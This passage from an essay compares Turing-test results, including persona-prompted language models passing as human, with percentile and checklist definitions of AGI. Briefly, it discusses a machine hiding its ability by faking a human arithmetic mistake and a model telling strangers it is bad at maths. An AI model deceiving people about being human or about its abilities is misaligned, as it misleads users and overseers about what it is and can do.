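Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, so the 95% interval for the average is 0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.97/√36, or from about −0.30 to 0.36. With no undecided verdicts, judges would be right 68% of the time at the upper end and 35% at the lower end, where the machine would seem more human than the humans. The experiment can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

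A pass rule of this kind also makes it easier for a machine to pass in a small experiment. If judges could really pick out the human 65% of the time, roughly half of all 36-game experiments would still show no statistically significant difference from chance, and the machine would pass. A better rule would set in advance how close to chance the judges' accuracy must be, and require the whole confidence interval to fall within that range. For a range of 45% to 55%, that would take about 360 games.

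Jones and Bergen's rule has the same weakness, although GPT-4.5 did well enough that its result didn't depend on it. Their rule also requires judges to identify ELIZA as a machine in the same experiment, a control that the Finnish test lacked.

The Finnish judges' reasons are more informative than their score. In 23 assessments they cited colloquial language as a sign of the human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. They noticed a real difference between the two witnesses but misread it, because they did not know that a language model could write colloquial Finnish. A judge who knew the model better could have used the same clue to identify it.

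### Whether better judges do better

If the problem with the Turing test is that ordinary judges are fallible, better judges should catch machines that ordinary judges miss. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond pass or fail* with written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 people saw pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a model, and were asked to pick out either the human's answer or the AI's.

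People found GPT-5's answers harder to tell from human ones than GPT-4's. On a scale where 0 is chance, they scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's, even though finding one identifies the other. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, so there were detectable differences that most people used poorly.

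*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in real conversations. It asked AI systems to pick the human witness in each of 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 76%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89%.

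The two language models did much worse when the witness had a persona prompt, though they still beat the human judges. Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%, while the human judges fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero stayed accurate against personas but scored only 59% on ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. All three automated judges were released after the models they judged and may have seen similar text in training. But they could only read the interrogators' questions, not ask their own. Hager and colleagues also found no steady improvement with longer transcripts, which is another reason to doubt that extra time alone helps much.

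The largest study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), reports 72,191 Turing-like tests on six tasks, including conversation, captioning images and naming the main colour in a scene. It compared 1,916 human judges with 10 AI judges, and even simple AI judges did better than the human judges.

So the critics are right that a pass with ordinary judges doesn't make a machine's writing equivalent to a person's, but it is less clear that the best available judge would make a better test of intelligence. A detector that relies on punctuation or word frequencies could catch a machine that reasons better than any human witness. Rahimov and colleagues instead want judges with experience of detecting language models, specialist witnesses such as software engineers, and tasks that include writing and debugging code. If a machine failed that test because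 it couldn't do the work, the failure would show a limit in its abilities.

Evidence on expert human judges is thin. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models did no better in the three-party games. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but not at picking out the human's, and they had no advantage with GPT-4. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 13 of the 17 human judges happened to come from computing. Their overall accuracy in three-minute group chats with small open models was 72%, but half of those they took for human were machines. None of these studies gave a skilled interrogator a couple of hours with a strong model that had a good persona, which is the test the critics ask for.

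Knowledge of a subject may help a judge more than knowledge of AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what a frightening climb is like and can tell when an answer about one is wrong. Questions about human experience were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, but there the interrogator and the witness were strangers with little in common.

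## The case for measuring skill against a percentile of people

A judge may be careless, or may identify a machine by its punctuation, but neither affects what the machine can do. Some researchers therefore leave out the judge and would call a system human-level if it does tasks as well as a stated percentage of people, whether or not anyone would mistake it for a person.

The best-known version is Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades systems on performance, which is how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks they do that well. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system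 outperforms everyone. The word "skilled" makes the standard harder to meet, since a system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A system can rate high on one task and low overall. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at that task. They thought that, as of September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals were competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks. To count as competent AGI, a system would have to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and they thought no public system had done so.

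Morris and colleagues reject the Turing test as a measure of AGI because it often shows how easy people are to fool, and because language models could already pass some versions of it. The second reason holds only if those models were not AGI, which the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig disputed at the time. Morris and colleagues do agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they want to measure what it can do.

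### Other standards of skill

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction they can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson later allowed that being able to automate a job is enough, since many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, suggests a list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, because probably no single person could pass them all.

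Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also worked on the levels, sets a lower bar he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" extends to feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg's proposed test, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, begins with a broad suite of ordinary tasks. If the system passes, teams of people with full access to it spend months looking for weak points. They work like hostile interrogators in a Turing test, but they look for tasks the system can't do rather than answers that sound like a machine.

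In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Each ability contributes up to 10% to the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

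*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) returns to percentiles. Its framework, also from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into its own set of ten faculties, including social cognition. A large sample of people does the same tasks as the machine, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The machine's result for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms.

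| Standard | What it measures | Comparison group | Who decides | How many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party Turing test | Seeming human in conversation | Ordinary human witnesses | Interrogators | One, on any subject |
| Morris and colleagues | Skill percentile | Adults who have the skill | A future benchmark | Most cognitive tasks, exact share undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score on a list of abilities | A well-educated adult | Anyone who grades the answers | All of them, for 100% |
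| Burnell and colleagues | Skill percentile | Representative adults with a secondary education | Test scores, with an outside audit | Ten faculties, no pass mark |
| Nilsson's employment test | Share of jobs a machine can do | People who do those jobs | Whoever calls the work acceptable | A list of jobs |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Ordinary cognitive tasks | Most people | A test suite, then teams seeking weak points | All typical tasks |

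Only the two DeepMind frameworks use percentiles in the strict sense. People also still have to judge whether an essay is good or a job is done well.

### Why a 73% win rate is not a 73rd percentile

With a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73%, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games. This is different from a skill percentile, which is the percentage of people whom a system beats at a task. ELIZA won 23% of its games, but nobody takes this as evidence that it is more intelligent than 23% of people.

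The win rate isn't even a reliable percentile of humanlikeness. If every witness seemed human to some fixed degree and interrogators always picked the one who seemed more so, a 73% win rate would mean that GPT-4.5 seemed more human than 73% of the people it was compared with. But if interrogators were inconsistent and picked GPT-4.5 over each person 73% of the time, it would have the same win rate while ranking above all of them.

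An example in Turing's 1950 paper shows that a more skilled answer can make a machine seem less human. His imaginary witness, asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A machine that gives the correct answer at once does better than almost any adult at mental arithmetic, but it also reveals that it is a machine. If it instead waits half a minute and makes the same mistake, it seems human, but the interrogator can't tell from that answer whether it is hiding its ability or can't add.

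The conflict is much larger in expert mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. No person had proved it, so the machine-assisted result is beyond any human percentile on that problem. A witness who produced such a proof in a Turing test would lose immediately. Judges in 1991 mistook a Shakespeare expert for a computer, and more recent judges were often right to treat ignorance as a sign of a human.

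The two measures reward conflicting answers, but a single system can do well on both by answering differently on each. The same model could help a mathematician with a proof and, given a persona prompt, tell a stranger that it is bad at maths. People also contribute to both results. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies for such mathematical work, much as researchers gave GPT-4.5 its persona.

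### Passing without intelligence, and failing with it

The look-up table that Maudlin used against the *Nature* comment comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block pointed out that a test with a time limit allows only a finite number of typed conversations. If programmers stored every one in which the machine's side makes sense, the machine could pass any test of that length by looking up its replies. When the judge typed a message, it would find a stored conversation that begins with that message and send the next line. When the judge replied, it would find one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block concluded that the only intelligence the machine showed would be the programmers'.

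The best reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. If the judge had only a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 10²⁴ stored replies for the fourth turn alone. By the fourteenth it would need 10⁸⁴, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Shieber argued along these lines in 2007 that a machine of realistic size could not pass a long enough test by memorising conversations. Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, and it does show that producing the right behaviour is not the same as being intelligent. But a real machine's behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. Shieber's argument is also a reason for longer tests, whether or not judges improve with time.

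The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that an intelligent machine could fail the test. His questions probe associations that people acquire by living among other people, such as how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a child's teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. People have never seen the word before, but their ratings tend to agree, so an interrogator who had surveyed the public beforehand could see which witness's ratings were out of line. French thought that only a machine that had experienced the world as humans do could pass, and that the test therefore detects human intelligence and would miss other kinds.

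Turing had already accepted part of this. He allowed in 1950 that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly for that reason, but said this needn't worry us if a machine could play the game well anyway. On that view, passing is some evidence of thinking and failing is little evidence against it, which is a good defence of using the test as evidence but a poor defence of using it as a definition. French's prediction looks weaker now that language models have passed without any human upbringing, presumably because they learn many of our associations from text. Still, the interrogators had no survey results to compare answers with, so this wasn't the test French had in mind.

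Another response to French's objection is to stop using humans as the target. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) asked language models to tell a copy of themselves from a different model imitating them. Model A passes against model B if B's chance of being right is no more than ½ + ε, where ε is a small allowance. The scores sorted nine models much as standard benchmarks did. The models acting as judges also asked more questions about science and logic than human interrogators usually do. The sample is small, but the result suggests that success at imitation matches skill more closely when the target is capable and the judge asks about what it can do.

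### Objections to percentiles

A percentile means little without the comparison group. Suppose one adult in ten can read music, and a machine reads it as well as the median member of that group. It is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults but the 95th of all adults, because it also beats the 90% who can't read music. Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about which group they use. Their rule calls for skilled adults, but they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, which doesn't show how it ranks among illustrators.

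Critics have accused those who define AGI of both lowering and raising the standard. Legg once described AGI as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus objected in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* that this subtly redefined the term and moved the goalposts from what he and Legg had discussed a year earlier. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the opposite complaint, that the term now sets a standard almost no human meets.

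Arithmetic supports the essay's argument. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least 50% of their sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, and if scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the figure would be one in eleven. An "average on everything" standard would therefore exclude most people, and a machine that failed it might still be as capable overall as many of them.

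Memorisation is more of a practical problem for exams than for conversation. Block's machine would need more storage than the universe could hold, but a machine could pass a fixed exam of 1,000 questions with only 1,000 stored answers. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones, because some companies train their models on material close to the tests. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and independent checks. Legg's months of probing go further because they restore a useful feature of Turing's test, an interrogator who can ask questions that nobody prepared for.

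Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns in a chapter for the OECD that human tests are designed to distinguish between people, or to judge whether a person is fit for something, and can mislead when machines take them. Examiners have no reason to test abilities that every candidate has. A law exam, for example, doesn't test whether candidates can store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored 0% for that ability in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, but got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

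Their scoring takes only ten points off for that zero. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain anything new between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and advise reporting the ten scores separately. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes the average, with an exponent *p* that controls how far strengths make up for weaknesses:

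AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is the score on one ability. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets its 57%. With *p* = ½ it gets 49%. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so the single zero makes the total 0%. The ten test results are the same in all three cases, so the choice of average can change the total more than several years of progress.

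The required number of tasks is just as unsettled. Morris and colleagues ask for "most" cognitive tasks in one place, but elsewhere expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. They also class systems only as narrow or general. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

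These measures are weakest on social skill, where the Turing test has the most to offer. Hendrycks and colleagues divide social skill among other abilities, putting empathy under common sense and the reading of facial expressions under image captioning. Burnell and colleagues treat it as a separate faculty but report large gaps in the available tests. Getting on with a suspicious stranger for fifteen minutes is a social task, and Jones and Bergen's games already include a human baseline. A win rate in such games could reasonably be one entry in a profile of skills, but not a substitute for the whole profile.

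### Where current models stand

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and compares the model with several proposed standards. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals the player must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

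The gap of 37 points came from the software around the model, so anyone assigning a level has to say what they are testing. Burnell and colleagues would assess the whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), *A Definition of AGI* also leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

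The latest published score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues is GPT-5's 57%, from October 2025. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the score is a poor guide to its current models. Burnell and colleagues give only invented profiles as illustrations. Morris and colleagues never built the benchmark that their levels require, so although the best systems are plainly past Expert in mathematics, nobody can say with much confidence whether they are Competent at most things. In the interview that The Decoder reported, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.
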